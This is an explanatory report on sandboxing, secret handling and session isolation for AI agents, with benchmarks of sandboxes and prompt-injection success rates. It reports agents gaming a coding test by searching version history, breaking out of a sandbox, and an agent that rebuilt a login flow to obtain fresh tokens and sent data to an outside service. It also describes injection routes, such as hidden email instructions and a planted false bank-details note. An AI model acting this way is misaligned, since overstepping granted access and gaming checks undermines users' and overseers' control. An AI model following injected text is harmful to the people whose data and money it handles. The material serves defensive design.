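# Runtime isolation and secret handling for AI agents that browse, call tools, read files and use credentials

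## How does an agent differ from an ordinary single-process application?

An AI agent is a system in which a large language model, a program that produces text in reply to text, calls tools in a loop to reach a goal. The tools are functions such as running a shell command, querying a database, opening a web page or sending an email. People use agents to write software, fill in forms, sort mail and buy things, and they usually give the agent access to their files and online accounts for this work. Runtime isolation means dividing a running system so that a fault in one part cannot reach the rest. Secret handling covers where passwords and keys are kept while the system runs and which parts of it can read or use them.

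Runtime isolation and secret handling are both much older than agents. Operating systems have kept programs out of one another's memory since time-sharing first let many people use one computer at once. The subject is pressing again because many agents send all their browsing, tool calls, file access and logins through one loop, under one user's identity. That chain of loop, process, identity and network connection is the agent's execution path, and a fault in any part of it can spread to the rest.

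### The agent loop

Suppose a clerk at a small firm asks an AI assistant to pay the October invoice from the paper supplier. The assistant then follows a pattern that *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) sets out as a short algorithm. The algorithm comes from a survey of agents built like OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that first appeared in November 2025 and runs on its user's own machine.

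The loop waits for an event, which may be a message, a call from a web service or a timer. A gateway checks whether the sender may use the agent at all. The harness is the ordinary software around the model that runs the loop, executes tool calls and applies policy. After the gateway check, it gathers standing instructions, notes from long-term memory, the conversation history, and descriptions of the available tools and skills. A skill is a written description of how to do a task with the tools. The harness joins these into a system prompt, adds the clerk's request and passes both to the model. Everything the model reads at a given step is its context.

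The model answers with text. If the answer contains a tool call, the harness parses the tool's name and arguments, runs the tool and appends the output to the context. The model then reads the whole context again, including the new output, and writes its next answer. The loop stops when the model signals that the task is complete or when the harness reaches its step limit.

For the October invoice, the model might first call a file reader, which puts the text of the supplier's PDF into the context. It might then open the supplier's portal in a browser where the firm is already logged in, look up the purchase order in the accounts database, consult an add-on that explains the bank's payment format, and finally call the payment tool. The model produces this sequence one step at a time instead of following one written by a programmer, and the text of the PDF is still in the context when the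 model composes the payment.

This makes prompt injection possible, where text in the context makes an agent follow instructions its user or operator did not intend. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Fable 5.1 gives the example of an email containing hidden instructions to forward a month of internal messages. A user asks the agent to summarize the inbox, the agent reads the hidden text, and if the attack works, it forwards the messages as if the user had requested it. The attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes without choosing a particular victim.

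### Whose authority does the agent use?

The model can only produce text. All of the agent's power comes from the harness that carries out the model's tool calls, and computer security has established terms for this kind of power.

A secret is a value that grants access, such as a password, a key, a token or a session cookie (the value a browser sends to show a site that the user has already logged in). Many secrets are bearer credentials, which work for whoever holds them. A bank that receives a valid bearer token cannot tell from the token whether the firm's assistant or a thief sent it.

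In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder gave the standard statement of the principle of least privilege, which says that every program and user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. Their main reason was that this limits the damage from an accident or error, so the principle applies even when there is no attacker. Pirch and colleagues apply it to agents, noting that a weather skill doesn't need access to private email and a spreadsheet skill doesn't need an unrestricted shell.

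Most programs have far more access than they need because of ambient authority, the power a program has merely by running as a particular user. When a clerk opens one document in a text editor, the editor could also open every other document she owns, because the operating system checks who is running the program but not which file she meant to open.

Ambient authority makes possible the problem that Norm Hardy (1988) named in *The Confused Deputy*. Hardy described a compiler on a commercial time-sharing system that had permission to write into a system directory, where it kept usage statistics. The same directory held the company's billing records. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and when one user named the billing file, the compiler overwrote it. The user had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, and it had no way to specify whether a given write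 should use its own authority or the user's. A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its own authority for someone who lacks that authority. The invoice assistant could become one because it can make payments for the firm and reads text that suppliers wrote.

Blast radius is everything that an attacker or a fault could read, change or send once one component fails. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, from May 2026, splits the risk of deploying an agent into the likelihood of a failure and the damage it could do. The company says that training and safeguards have steadily lowered the likelihood, while the possible damage grows with each new capability and grant of access.

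### Five differences

The firm could instead have bought an ordinary web application for its invoices, running as one process under one operating-system account, with code that matches each invoice to a purchase order and pays it. How much of the agent's danger is new compared with that application?

The clearest difference is who chooses the next operation. Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026) observe in *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* that programmers fix most of the workflow of traditional software in advance, whereas an agent can determine its workflow during the run, based on the task and the input. An invoice for an unusual amount may change which branch of its code the web application follows, but it cannot add a branch. The agent can call any of its tools in any order with any arguments. This is a matter of degree, and Kim and colleagues place agents on a scale from simple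 chatbots, through workflows fixed by a developer, to workflows invented by the model. An agent with a mostly fixed workflow is less flexible, but an attacker has less to redirect.

An agent's language model also has no separate channels for instructions and data. Its instructions, the clerk's request and the supplier's PDF all reach it as one run of text, and the model itself has to work out which parts are orders and which are information. Ordinary software can also let input become instruction. For example, if a programmer pastes a customer's text straight into a database command, a hostile customer can write part of the command. But that bug has a known fix, because databases can accept commands and data separately. Operators do put security rules into a model's standing instructions, but Pirch and colleagues point out that these rules are only suggestions to the model, which later text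 in the context can override.

Both designs leave credentials exposed. The web application keeps its database password in memory or in a configuration file, where an intruder who takes over the process can read it. An agent's keys often sit in files or settings that its own file and shell tools can open. Anything a tool prints also goes into the context, and may then be saved in the session history, logs and long-term memory. Pirch and colleagues note that intermediate messages may hold sensitive data even when the user never sees them. Reading one file can therefore copy a secret into several places that were not meant to store secrets.

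An ordinary application may hold authority for longer than an agent does, since a server can keep the same database password for years, but each request uses that password only briefly and for a purpose fixed in code. An agent may keep a session (one bounded run for one user or task) open for hours, with a stranger's text in its context the whole time. Many agents also carry memory from one session to the next. When an agent condenses its notes to save space, injected text can survive and influence later runs, in which the agent may hold different permissions.

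Finally, an agent's actions are harder to predict than the web application's, which may matter most to someone who has to approve the system. A reviewer can read the web application's source and list the operations it could perform. A skill's text doesn't allow this because, as Pirch and colleagues explain, the same skill can lead to different tool calls depending on the model, the task and whatever else is in the context. Agents can also act unexpectedly without an attacker. Anthropic reports that its models have searched a project's version history for the answers to a coding test and, to finish a task, have broken out of a sandbox, an environment that limits which files, processes and network destinations the code inside it can reach. A reviewer who wants a firm bound on an agent's effects therefore has to look at what its tools and credentials permit.

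An intruder who hijacks an ordinary web server gets every secret in its process, and a carelessly built server can expose as much to damage as a carelessly built agent. But an agent can be easier to hijack. Hijacking a server normally requires a software flaw, which the attacker has to find and the vendor can repair, while a paragraph of text can be enough to redirect an agent. Agents also have ordinary software flaws. By May 2026, OpenClaw had more than 100 entries in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, five of them critical and 41 of high severity.

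### The operating-system analogy

An agent is a powerful program that takes direction from people it should not trust, and operating systems have dealt with a similar problem for half a century. Pirch and colleagues base their analysis on this similarity. They compare the model to the user of a computer, and the harness, which they call the agent runtime, to the kernel, the core of the operating system that decides which requests to grant. In their comparison, tools correspond to system calls, the narrow set of requests a program can make of the kernel. Skills correspond to programs, the context to working memory, and files to the disk.

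Pirch and colleagues compare the model to the user of an operating system. A user can fall for a phishing email or install a malicious program, but a well-designed operating system still keeps that user out of other people's files. Pirch and colleagues want a harness to restrict the model in the same way. They doubt that models can be made resistant to manipulation in the foreseeable future, so they treat the model as wholly untrusted and ask which protections would hold even if an attacker dictated every word it wrote.

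Agents lack the process isolation that separates programs on an ordinary computer. When a script runs several programs in a row, each has its own memory and receives only what the previous one deliberately passed on. A privileged program can therefore read a protected file without exposing its contents to the next program. In an agent, the results of all the tools collect in one shared context, so the contents of a file and a web page are both present when the model generates a call to the payment tool. Pirch and colleagues examined four agents closely (OpenClaw, IronClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw), including attack tests in which several protections failed. They found no deliberate separation of this kind in any of them, though some happened by accident when an agent summarized an overfull context.

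A second, less fundamental difference is privilege separation. A kernel runs at a higher privilege than the programs it controls, and the processor enforces the difference. In many agents of this type, the model's output, tool execution, memory and file access all share one trust domain inside one application, so the checks have no more privilege than what they check. Engineers can fix this with known techniques, such as moving the checks into a separate process.

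The shared context is a harder problem. Pirch and colleagues suggest giving each tool call its own small context with explicit inputs and outputs, which they consider feasible. This can keep the agent from following instructions hidden in a supplier's invoice, but the payment call still needs at least an amount and an account number from that invoice. A false account number contains no instruction, so separation would not stop it. Kim and colleagues list this as a separate kind of attack, malicious data injection, and their examples include attacker-supplied values for financial parameters.

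### Sixteen routes through one assistant

*Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu et al., 2026) argues that prompt injection, tool misuse and memory poisoning often share one structural cause, a loss of isolation at some boundary, even though they look like separate problems. The paper sorts the research by the boundary where isolation first fails, because the damage usually shows up somewhere else. The invoice assistant can be analyzed in a similar way, by listing where outside material gets in and what it could reach.

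Outside material enters at four points:

- a web page, here the supplier's portal
- a tool result, such as a database record with a comment field that suppliers fill in
- a file, here the PDF of the invoice
- an extension, meaning third-party code or instructions added to the agent, here the add-on for the bank's payment format

The firm has four assets to protect:

- the logged-in browser session
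- its files, among them contracts and payroll
- the write actions of its tools, which can pay, send email and edit the ledger
- the stored credentials, such as the key to the accounts database

Four entry points and four assets make sixteen pairs. On one shared execution path all sixteen are open, meaning that nothing outside the model blocks the route from the entry point to the asset. For example, a comment in the database could lead the agent to misuse the portal login, and the PDF could lead it to read out the database key. An attack along an open route may still fail, since the model may well ignore the hostile text. A measure closes a pair when software outside the model blocks the route regardless of what the model writes.

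The count is crude in important ways. An extension may bring code that runs inside the harness's own process, where it can take the stored credentials without manipulating the model. Pairs can also chain. For example, text on a web page may get the agent to save a note, which the agent then reads as a file the next week. And some pairs have to stay partly open for the assistant to be useful. It must be able to make payments based on invoices, so the firm can restrict the route from file to payment, say with a list of known payees and a cap on the amount, but cannot block it entirely.

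### Why not train the model to resist?

Most of the sixteen routes would matter much less if models reliably ignored injected instructions. Developers have made considerable progress on this. VentureBeat reported from Anthropic's February 2026 system card that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 failed every time in a constrained coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate had reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In May, Anthropic reported that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded roughly 0.1% of the time for single attempts and 5–6% after 100 adaptive attempts on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan.

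The September figures for Claude Fable 5.1 come from a different Gray Swan benchmark than the May figures, so the two sets are not directly comparable. Gray Swan built the September benchmark from 1,804 attacks in public competitions that had worked across many models. Anthropic reports that attackers succeeded against Fable 5.1 0.1% of the time with one attempt, 0.7% with ten and 1.0% with fifteen. Most of the successes were in tasks where the model operated a screen, where the rate was 4.1% with fifteen attempts. Among other developers' models, the lowest rate with fifteen attempts was 9.2%, for Gemini 3.7 Flash, and most were between 24% and 53%.

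Even rates this low matter when an attacker can send the same text to many agents. Attacks succeeded against Fable 5.1, together with an older model that takes over when a safety filter intervenes, in five of 7,124 runs (about 0.07%). If a thousand agents each read a hostile email, and each has an independent chance of obeying it at that rate, the chance that at least one obeys is 1 − (1 − 0.0007)<sup>1000</sup>, or about one half. This is only a rough indication of scale, because real emails differ from benchmark attacks and the trials would not be independent.

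A bigger difficulty is that the September benchmark replays a fixed collection of attacks. Anthropic itself warns that fixed collections can give false comfort, because a model may handle the familiar patterns and fall to a new one. *BrowseSafe++* (2026), an October benchmark for agents that use the web, measures how large the gap can be. Seven models faced 1,024 tasks, first with an original injection and then with an attacker that could revise its text in response to the agent, up to 64 attempts in all. The original injections succeeded on between 0.49% and 4.00% of tasks. After revision the rate was 30.66% for the most resistant model and between 78.81% and 95.41% for five of the seven. Results for four of the models show how much the attacker's goal matters:

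| Model | Original injection | After revision, goal: change the agent's answer | After revision, goal: change something in the application | After revision, all goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 40.57% | 7.90% | 30.66% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 81.43% | 28.52% | 65.23% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 86.00% | 59.45% | 78.81% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 96.86% | 83.51% | 92.87% |

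GPT-5.5 had the lowest attack success rate of the four models against the original injections, but more than twice Sonnet 5's rate after the injections were revised, so scores on fixed attacks are a poor guide even to how models rank. The attacks had two goals, altering the agent's answer and changing something in the application, and the second is closer to paying a false invoice. Sonnet 5 resists the second far better than the first, but those attacks still succeed in roughly one task in thirteen, which is a lot for a tool that moves money.

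Anthropic reasonably objects to treating results from adaptive attacks as forecasts, because real attackers typically do not know the deployment they are targeting and repeated attempts raise their chance of detection. But attackers can practice on other systems first. In Anthropic's own browser tests, attacks that testers had developed against Opus 4.7 still worked on more recent models when those models ran without additional safeguards.

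Other results from the second half of 2026 support the same conclusion. *INFUSE* (2026) tested models from several families with no added defences and found that an average of 19.6% of attack runs ended in compromise when a language model judged the outcome, and 15.4% when a simpler automatic check did. In OpenAI's tests, as reported in TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), GPT-5.6 had low failure rates against injections typed into the chat and higher ones against attacks that came through tools and outside content, where an agent spends most of its time. According to *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), fewer than 1% of the attacks that humans wrote for an earlier competition succeed against some recent models, but attacks that adapt still succeed against models.

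Researchers who train models to resist injection acknowledge this limit. *RAISED* (2026), which presents one such training method, claims robustness only against attacks fixed in advance. It also reports a test with an adaptive attacker, but the attacker never got enough signal to improve, and the paper does not count the attacker's failure as evidence of safety.

Resistance to injected text does not address attacks in which the instruction comes from the user. In February 2026, in a controlled exercise, a researcher at Anthropic phished a colleague into starting the company's coding agent with a prompt that looked like routine work but included a step that sent the colleague's cloud credentials to an outside address. The agent completed the theft in 24 of 25 repetitions. The model's defences take the user's wishes as the standard, so an instruction supplied by the user gave no grounds for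 suspicion. Anthropic says a human contractor with the same script would have done the same thing. In its view, only limits in the agent's environment hold in such a case: a file boundary that keeps the credentials out of reach, and a network rule that blocks the upload regardless of who requested it.

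## What does a sandbox keep an agent's code and files away from?

In Anthropic's phishing exercise, the agent could steal cloud credentials because the code it ran had the same disk access as the employee who started the agent. A sandbox removes most of that access, whatever the model writes. The protection depends on what the sandbox shares with the host (the machine it runs on) and which parts of the agent run inside it.

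### What enforces the boundary?

The lightest sandboxes are rules that the host's kernel applies to a process and everything it starts. Seatbelt does this on macOS. On Linux, Landlock limits which files a process can read or write and, in newer versions, which network ports it can connect to. Seccomp limits which system calls it can make, and bubblewrap starts a program with a restricted view of the file system. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) points out that a running process can add Landlock restrictions but never remove them. Hijacked code therefore cannot lift its own limits, but a user who wants to give the program access to another folder has to restart it.

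A container packages a program with its own files and gives it a separate view of processes and the network. The program still runs on the host's kernel, so a flaw in that kernel may let the code escape. gVisor puts a second kernel, written as an ordinary program, between the container and the host. This second kernel handles the contained program's system calls and makes only a limited set of calls to the host's kernel. The extra step slows system calls, and some build tools do not work well with gVisor.

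A microVM is a small virtual machine that has its own operating-system kernel and starts quickly for one task or agent. The processor's virtualization features separate it from the host, and hostile code would have to break the program that manages the virtual machine to escape. Amazon uses Firecracker microVMs to run customers' code in its Lambda and Fargate services (Prasakis, 2026, *SideKernel*).

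WebAssembly puts the sandbox boundary inside a language runtime. The code runs within another program, which gives it a private block of memory and only the functions the developer chose to supply. The sandbox needs no kernel of its own, but developers have to compile their software to WebAssembly, and the host's safety depends on the runtime having no exploitable flaws.

*AI Code Sandboxes* (2026) measures how much of the host is exposed in five products (three microVMs, gVisor and one container). Andronchik and Lokhmakov ran the same data-analysis workload in each and counted the different system calls that reached the host's kernel. They also tried 28 ways of reading details of the host, such as its processor model or disk serial numbers.

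| Kind of sandbox | Kernel the code sees | Different system calls reaching the host | Host details leaked, out of 28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container | The host's | 62 | 10 |
| gVisor | gVisor's imitation of one | 41 | 2 |
| MicroVMs | Their own | 8–25 | 0–1 |

Andronchik and Lokhmakov trace the container's leaks to the shared kernel, while the one microVM leak came from a default setting that an operator can change. Fewer system calls mean fewer places where a flaw in the host could matter, but the count doesn't measure how many flaws those places contain.

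Process rules are harder to rank. Prasakis accepts that containers isolate less than microVMs but leaves open how Seatbelt compares, since Seatbelt shares the host's kernel and also relies on that kernel to enforce its policy. In *Sandlock*, Wang and Zheng (2026) built a sandbox from Landlock and seccomp and excluded kernel flaws from the threats it covers. They recommend a microVM where several customers' potentially hostile code shares a machine.

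### Start-up time and overhead

A coding agent can run dozens of short commands a minute, so if each command has its own sandbox, startup delays matter more than they do for a web application, which starts once and may run for weeks. In Wang and Zheng's tests, printing a line of text inside Sandlock took about 6 milliseconds, roughly 5 more than without a sandbox. The container system Docker took about 44 times as long as Sandlock, or a quarter of a second. They also give approximate figures, which they did not benchmark, of 30 milliseconds for bubblewrap, 100 for Firecracker and 200 for gVisor. Once it had started, the Redis database handled as many requests inside Sandlock as outside it, within measurement error, but only about 76% as many inside Docker.

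When a sandbox starts, loading software often takes longer than setting up the isolation. In *Readie*, Sivaraman, Li and colleagues (2026) timed a container whose packaged files were not yet on the machine. It took 17.4 seconds before it could run a script that used three common Python libraries, including 15.0 seconds to download and unpack the layer that held them. Restoring a snapshot, a saved copy of the sandbox's memory with a library already loaded, took between 0.29 and 0.42 seconds. In their tests, restoring took about 0.32 seconds plus 0.0031 seconds per megabyte, so a 200-megabyte snapshot would take a little under a second.

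Choosing what to put in a snapshot is hard because an agent decides each step after seeing the result of the previous one. Sivaraman and colleagues examined 6,833 agent sessions, and in 30.8% of them the agent needed new packages after its first turn.

A sandbox that stays up for a whole session incurs the start-up delay only once. *AgentBound* (2025) tested this with servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that agents use to discover and call tools on separate servers. Running those servers in containers delayed their start but added negligible overhead afterwards. However, whatever one command leaves behind in a long-lived sandbox is still there for the next, which matters most when the sandbox is reused for another user or task.

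### The whole agent, its code, or single commands?

Anthropic has published a different design for each of its three main agent products. On its chat site, claude.ai, code that Claude writes runs in a gVisor container on the company's servers, with files that last for one session. The container cannot reach the user's machine, so Anthropic was mainly concerned with protecting its infrastructure and keeping customers apart, which are familiar problems for any company that runs other people's code. The agent can also do less under this design, because it has no lasting workspace and no access to the user's files.

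Claude Code, a coding agent, runs on the developer's own machine. It sandboxes individual commands, using Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. Sandboxed commands can read files and can write inside the project folder, but by default they have no network access. A privileged process outside the sandbox decides whether to apply these limits to each command. Anthropic acknowledges that a persuasive injected prompt or a tired user's click can cause that process to run a command without the limits.

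*External sandboxes for coding agents* (Willison, 2026) describes three prototypes that run every command a coding agent issues in a separate Linux environment, which can access only the folders and network hosts the user allows. The prototypes are based on WebAssembly, Apple's container software and the QEMU virtual machine, and they work with Claude Code, Codex and Pi.

Claude Cowork does general office work, and many of its users cannot read shell commands. Anthropic therefore wanted a boundary that never required users to judge one. The first version ran the whole agent, including its loop, in a full virtual machine on the user's computer. The machine had its own kernel, files and processes, and its only access to the host was to a settings folder and the workspace folder the user had selected. No process outside the virtual machine had the authority to grant an exception.

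Running the agent loop inside the virtual machine turned out to be fragile. If the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork was unusable, and the agent could not help the user find out why. Anthropic moved the loop onto the host and kept code execution inside the virtual machine. It considers the effect on security minimal, because the virtual machine still controls which files and destinations the agent's code can reach. That argument is reasonable for the code, but the harness now processes hostile text on the host, so a flaw in the harness could do more damage than before. In Anthropic's experience, hypervisors, the programs that run virtual machines, have been dependable, and the software a company builds around them is often the weakest layer.

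Microsoft moved to a similar design for its Azure SRE Agent, which investigates and repairs faults in cloud systems. The first version kept the harness, the tools, the credentials and the code written by the model on one machine. Microsoft reports that in an early test, the agent's short-lived token for the code-hosting site GitHub expired. The agent read the harness's source code, rebuilt the login procedure, asked a researcher to complete it and saved the new tokens to disk. On another occasion, it had no tool for reading a screenshot, so it uploaded the test image to a free text-recognition service on the public internet.

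No attacker was involved in either incident. Microsoft concluded that better checks inside the harness would not have solved the problem, because code running beside a check can inspect it, change it or stop it. It split the system so that the model's reasoning and the harness stay in a trusted runtime, while each agent's tools and code run in that agent's own microVM. Microsoft chose microVMs over containers so that every agent would have its own kernel. According to Microsoft's documentation, the runtime communicates with the microVM only through structured calls, and two other services handle credentials and outgoing traffic. Each tool call starts a fresh process inside the microVM. When the call is complete, that process and everything it launched end, which clears away leftover processes without the overhead of starting a new virtual machine each time.

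The two companies run extensions in different places. Microsoft runs MCP tools inside the microVM. Anthropic moved Cowork's local MCP servers out of the virtual machine because they were hard to audit there, tended to break when the machine updated, and sometimes needed a database or other program on the host. It now treats them like other software a user installs and lets administrators decide which to allow. If the invoice assistant's bank add-on were an MCP server, Microsoft's arrangement would keep the add-on's code away from the payroll files, while under Anthropic's the firm would have to trust the add-on with them.

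### From approval prompts to boundaries

Claude Code originally relied on its user for protection. It could read files freely but had to ask before writing to them, running shell commands or using the network. Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of these requests and paid less attention to each one as the number grew. Adding the sandbox cut prompts by 84%, because the agent no longer had to ask about most actions inside the boundary. Experienced users automatically approve actions about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more. Anthropic doubts that this way of supervising agents will work as well once they run longer commands and operate in groups.

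Even an attentive user may not have enough information to judge an agent's request. Zhong and colleagues studied 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents misusing their access to files. Automatic approval contributed to 80 of them and uninformative approval prompts to 31. For example, a request to run a set-up script looks routine and doesn't show what the script will do.

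Filters that match the text of a command have the same weakness, because many different commands can delete the same file. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) describes an automated test of 1,709 lists of forbidden commands from GitHub. Between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists were fragile, depending on the class of bypass. A file boundary avoids this problem by controlling access to the file instead of checking the wording of the command.

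Anthropic also offers an automatic approver for Claude Code, called auto mode. It catches about 83% of overeager actions (those that go beyond what the user wanted) before they run. Anthropic uses auto mode where a firm boundary is unavailable, but does not consider it a substitute for one.

Sandboxes have not eliminated the need for human approval. A sandbox cannot distinguish a correct payment from a mistaken one, and Microsoft's current production policy for the SRE Agent allows reads without approval, requires approval for writes and blocks deletions. Many sandboxes also bring back approval prompts when an agent needs to go outside them. Zhong and colleagues compared six coding agents and found that Codex and Cursor turn on a sandbox by default but can fall back to running a command outside it. Claude Code, Gemini CLI and VS Code Copilot made the sandbox optional, and OpenCode had none.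 When a sandbox blocks legitimate work, repeated offers to rerun commands without it push users to turn it off altogether.

### Which files can the agent still reach?

An agent has to work on real files, so the user or the harness mounts some of the host's folders, making them visible inside the sandbox. The sandbox doesn't protect whatever is in those folders. In 42% of the incidents and demonstrated attacks whose extent Zhong and colleagues could establish, the harm went beyond the agent's project to system files, personal files or secrets. Mounting only the project folder addresses those cases but does little for the others, where the agent damaged files it needed for the task.

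Cowork offers three kinds of mount: read-only, read-write, and read-write without deletion. The third gives limited protection, because an agent that cannot delete a contract can still replace its text with a placeholder. Of the harmful operations that Zhong and colleagues classified, 44% were overwrites, 39% were deletions, and 17% were leaks of secrets, which need only read access. Claude Code allows reads by default, so the agent's commands can read private files, and protecting those files depends on the block on network access.

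A symbolic link is a small file that points to another location, and opening it opens whatever is there. A sandbox that checks only the written path can also let an agent use a link inside an approved folder to open a private file elsewhere on the disk. Anthropic warns that the software must follow the link and then check the real location.

If a program approves a path and the kernel then reads that path again, other code can change it in between. Wang and Zheng avoid this by giving the path rules to Landlock, so that the kernel applies them when it opens the file.

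Suppose the firm runs the invoice assistant's code and file tools in a virtual machine and mounts only the folder of incoming invoices, read-only. Text from the supplier's portal, the database or the PDF can then no longer lead the agent to the payroll or contract files. That closes three of the sixteen routes, or four if the bank add-on also runs in the virtual machine. The code also can't read keys stored in unmounted files. The logged-in browser session and the payment tool are as exposed as before.

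### Can the user undo what the agent did?

Some designs make changes reversible for files the agent must be able to change. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that sits between the agent and the disk. When the agent edits, renames or deletes a file, YoloFS records the change separately and leaves the original alone, but the agent sees the new version. At the end, the user reviews the changes and commits them to disk or discards them, a step the agent cannot perform itself.

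By default, YoloFS also takes a snapshot after every command and shows the agent which files the command changed, so the agent can notice a mistake and undo it. Reading a secret can't be undone, so YoloFS asks the user before allowing access to sensitive locations.

In 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents using YoloFS noticed and undid the damage in eight. In the other three, the agent thought the changes were part of the job, but YoloFS still held them so the user could reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded 99% of the time, the same rate as without YoloFS, and needed less input from the user.

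Undoing files alone can leave an agent's environment in an inconsistent state. A program that is still running may remember the contents of a file that the rollback has removed, and if the rollback covers only the program, it may resume work on files that have since changed. Dong, Du and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaBox*, restore files and running processes together. They found that between steps an agent changes on average only 12.2% of its process memory and about 0.005% of its files, so DeltaBox saves the differences instead of copying everything. They set it beside several existing methods:

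| Method | Save | Restore | Restores files | Restores processes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaBox | 10.83 ms | 1.86 ms | Yes | Yes |
| E2B | 1,072.0 ms | 424.7 ms | Yes | Yes |
| CubeSandbox | 839.8 ms | 643.9 ms | Yes | Yes |
| Firecracker snapshot | 200 ms–2 s | 120–700 ms | No | Yes |
| Docker commit and restart | 50 ms–10 s | 1–10 s | Yes | No |

DeltaBox saves state while the agent waits for the model's next answer, so saving doesn't hold the agent up. Dong and colleagues designed it mainly for agents that try many solutions to a problem and for training, where a system constantly returns to earlier states. It would also be fast enough to save a restore point before every risky command.

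None of this reaches beyond the sandbox. A rollback can restore the firm's ledger file, but it cannot recall a payment or an email.

### What does isolation break?

Sandboxes can block work the user wants done. In 41 of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, the sandbox was a poor fit for the task. Some sandboxes stopped test suites, software builds or access to a graphics processor, while others left the agent free to delete project files or leak credentials that the user had shared with the sandbox. Microsoft's SRE Agent comes with more than 700 Python packages but does not support installing arbitrary additional ones, so a task that needs a package that isn't included may fail.

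These difficulties may help explain why many people run agents without a sandbox. In Prasakis's survey of 68 coding-agent users, 26 (38%) used a sandbox, seven had stopped, and 35 had never used one. Of those 35, 60% had not considered it, and about a quarter thought the benefit was not worth the effort. Current and former users complained most about networking, setting up their tools and logins again, and sharing files with the host. Prasakis recruited respondents through a professional network, a start-up community and a university course, and treats the survey as informal. A third of respondents worked in security, so sandbox use among developers in general may well be lower.

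Isolation can also prevent a company's security software from monitoring an agent. Many firms install endpoint-security software, which checks the programs on each computer for signs of an attack. When business customers asked why theirs could not see what Cowork was doing, Anthropic explained that the virtual machine that confines the agent also keeps the security software out. From the host, Cowork appears as a single process whose internal activity is hidden. Administrators can export event logs afterwards, but Anthropic concedes that this is not live monitoring. A firm that adopts such a sandbox gives up some ability to detect an attack in exchange for a tighter limit on the damage.

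### Four current products

*Sandboxing AI Coding Agents* (Amiet, November 2026), from Kudelski Security, compares four products. OpenShell and nono rely on process rules, while Docker Sandboxes and Microsandbox rely on microVMs.

Nono uses Seatbelt on macOS and Landlock on Linux, and its limits last for the life of the process. On Windows it works only through WSL2, which runs a real Linux kernel, according to Help Net Security's *Nono* (2026). NVIDIA's OpenShell uses Landlock for files and seccomp for system calls, and it automatically sets up a local Docker gateway, according to the company's product page *What is the best tool for sandboxing an AI coding agent* (2026). Both products suit a developer who wants little delay and is mainly worried about an agent's mistakes.

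Docker Sandboxes and Microsandbox each give the agent its own kernel. *Docker Sandboxes vs. Containers*, which Sekaran and Selajev wrote for Docker, explains that each Docker sandbox also has a private copy of Docker's engine, the program that builds and runs containers. Prasakis ran 23 tests of whether microVM products had built-in features that users had found lacking elsewhere. The tests measured convenience, not resistance to attack. Docker Sandboxes passed 19, as did Prasakis's own product, SideKernel, and Microsandbox passed 12. Unlike Microsandbox, Docker Sandboxes could open a network port while the sandbox was running, list the domains the agent had contacted and store the user's own secrets. Of the two, only Microsandbox is open source.

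There is much less evidence on which product is safest. Rashidi reviewed 39 papers on the security of running agents' code and found that researchers almost never compare isolation designs on a shared benchmark. TNG Technology Consulting's *AI Insight #5* describes one small practical test, from September 2026, of Claude Code's sandbox, nono and two of TNG's own products against six kinds of attack. None of the four blocked everything, but all did better than no sandbox.

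Products can also be combined. *Layered sandboxing for AI agents* (Geiger, 2026) recommends pairing OpenShell with the sandboxed containers of Red Hat's OpenShift platform, which run inside lightweight virtual machines. Red Hat sells the platform, but the technical case is sound because process rules can restrict individual files inside the virtual machine, and its separate kernel still protects the host if those rules fail.

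## How are sessions and users kept apart?

Per-session isolation gives each session its own state and access, so that one session cannot read or change anything that belongs to another. A sandbox limits what an agent's code can reach during one run, but many agents run for months and serve several people. If the next user's session starts in the same sandbox or loads the same saved notes, an attack on one session can affect another.

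A new container for each session provides only part of this. The harness has to separate seven things:

| Part of the session | What can cross over if sessions share it |
|---|---|
| Context | Another user's messages, or injected text |
| Working files | Private documents and altered scripts |
| Processes | A program still running from an earlier task |
| Caches | Traces of other users' requests |
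| Memory | Saved facts, preferences and instructions |
| Logs | Copies of secrets and private text |
| Credentials | The power to act in another user's accounts |

Caches and logs can carry data out of a session. Services that run models often save computation by reusing stored intermediate results when two requests begin with the same text. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), a review of MCP security, cites an experiment in which researchers exploited this reuse to recover large portions of other users' queries. OpenClaw's *Session management* describes an incognito session that stays in working memory and expires within 24 hours. When such a session runs on the Codex runtime, however, Codex still writes each user message to a diagnostic log on disk, and no setting turns this off.

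### How can a fresh sandbox inherit an old compromise?

Anthropic points out that an injection in product memory, a mounted folder or the stored state of a scheduled agent comes back every time the agent starts. Suppose a hostile PDF leads the invoice assistant to save a note in October saying that a supplier has new bank details. The firm then deletes the sandbox, but in November the harness starts a clean one and loads the saved notes, including the false one. Hostile text in a shared service can have the same effect, for example if it is in a database record that every session reads.

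Turning off an agent's memory feature may not be enough to keep sessions apart. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes research on agents whose system prompts gave them misaligned goals. Some of these agents passed those goals on through shared files even when the memory interface was disabled.

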